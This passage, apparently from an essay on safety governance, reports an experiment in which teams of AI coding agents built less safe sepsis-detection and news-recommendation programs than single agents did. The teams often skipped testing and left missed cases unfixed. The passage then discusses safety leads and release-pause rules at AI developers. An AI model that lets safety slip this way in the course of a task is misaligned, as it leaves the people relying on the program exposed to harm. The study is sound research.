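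Teams tended to choose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task was a poor predictor of its result on the other.

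The table gives the average gain in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

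The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any other agent's work. On the sepsis task, having a lead closed the gap on average. Making every programmer personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did asking them to review each other's work or to refer concerns to the manager. On the news task, a lead alone had almost no effect. The most reliable arrangement on both tasks was a lead plus a document the manager wrote at the start, setting out what a safe system had to do.

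Srinivasan and colleagues also had another model read the transcripts. On the sepsis task, agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice missed cases and try to fix them. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between a single agent and a team, and 76% of the gain from a safety lead. On the news task, they accounted for 16% of the gap, which was not significant. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but not the behaviours, so the percentages are weaker evidence about causes than the gains are.

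The researchers were partly inspired by work on people, including a 1968 study of bystanders in emergencies and a book on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Applying their numbers to a company would still be risky. Developers train these agents to follow instructions closely, which may make them unusually reluctant to step outside an assigned task. The agents also had no careers to protect and were copies of one model working towards shared goals, whereas a human safety lead may want something different from her colleagues, and they may resent her changing their work. People can also do things that the agents in an ordinary team could not, such as mentioning a worry to a friend on another team.

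The more transferable finding is that responsibility helped when it came with authority. Many companies have a head of safety who is responsible for everything but can change very little without an executive's approval, and the experiment gives no reason to expect much from that role.

### One strong subgroup or several weak ones

A single strong subgroup is most dangerous when it alone has the information and its members all lean the same way, as on the Joint Committee. Several weak subgroups are most dangerous when the facts about a serious risk are spread among them, as they were among OpenAI's staff before the Hugging Face breach. Risks from advanced models often take this form, so having several weak subgroups currently seems the more pressing danger for an AI developer. That would change if a strong safety group began to keep its findings from the board.

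A developer can get much of the benefit of both arrangements by making one named person responsible for the whole risk and giving the evidence to several bodies, much as several committees received evidence after 1977. The board committee, the security team and an outside evaluator could all see the same test results without each having to decide what to do about them.

Stopping a release can also require fewer people than approving one. Suppose a safety lead can pause a release alone, like the auditor in the earlier proposal, and the pause ends only if two members of a three-person board committee vote to lift it. One person can then make the others look at a problem, but releasing the model against her advice takes at least three people, the chief executive and two directors. The directors would still need to examine the evidence themselves, because a person who knows that two others must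 also agree may check less carefully.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule on serious alerts would be a good place to try naming one responsible person, because with three teams on the same alert, each could reasonably think another is handling it. OpenAI could name one person on each shift who has to respond, and automatically pause the activity if that person doesn't.
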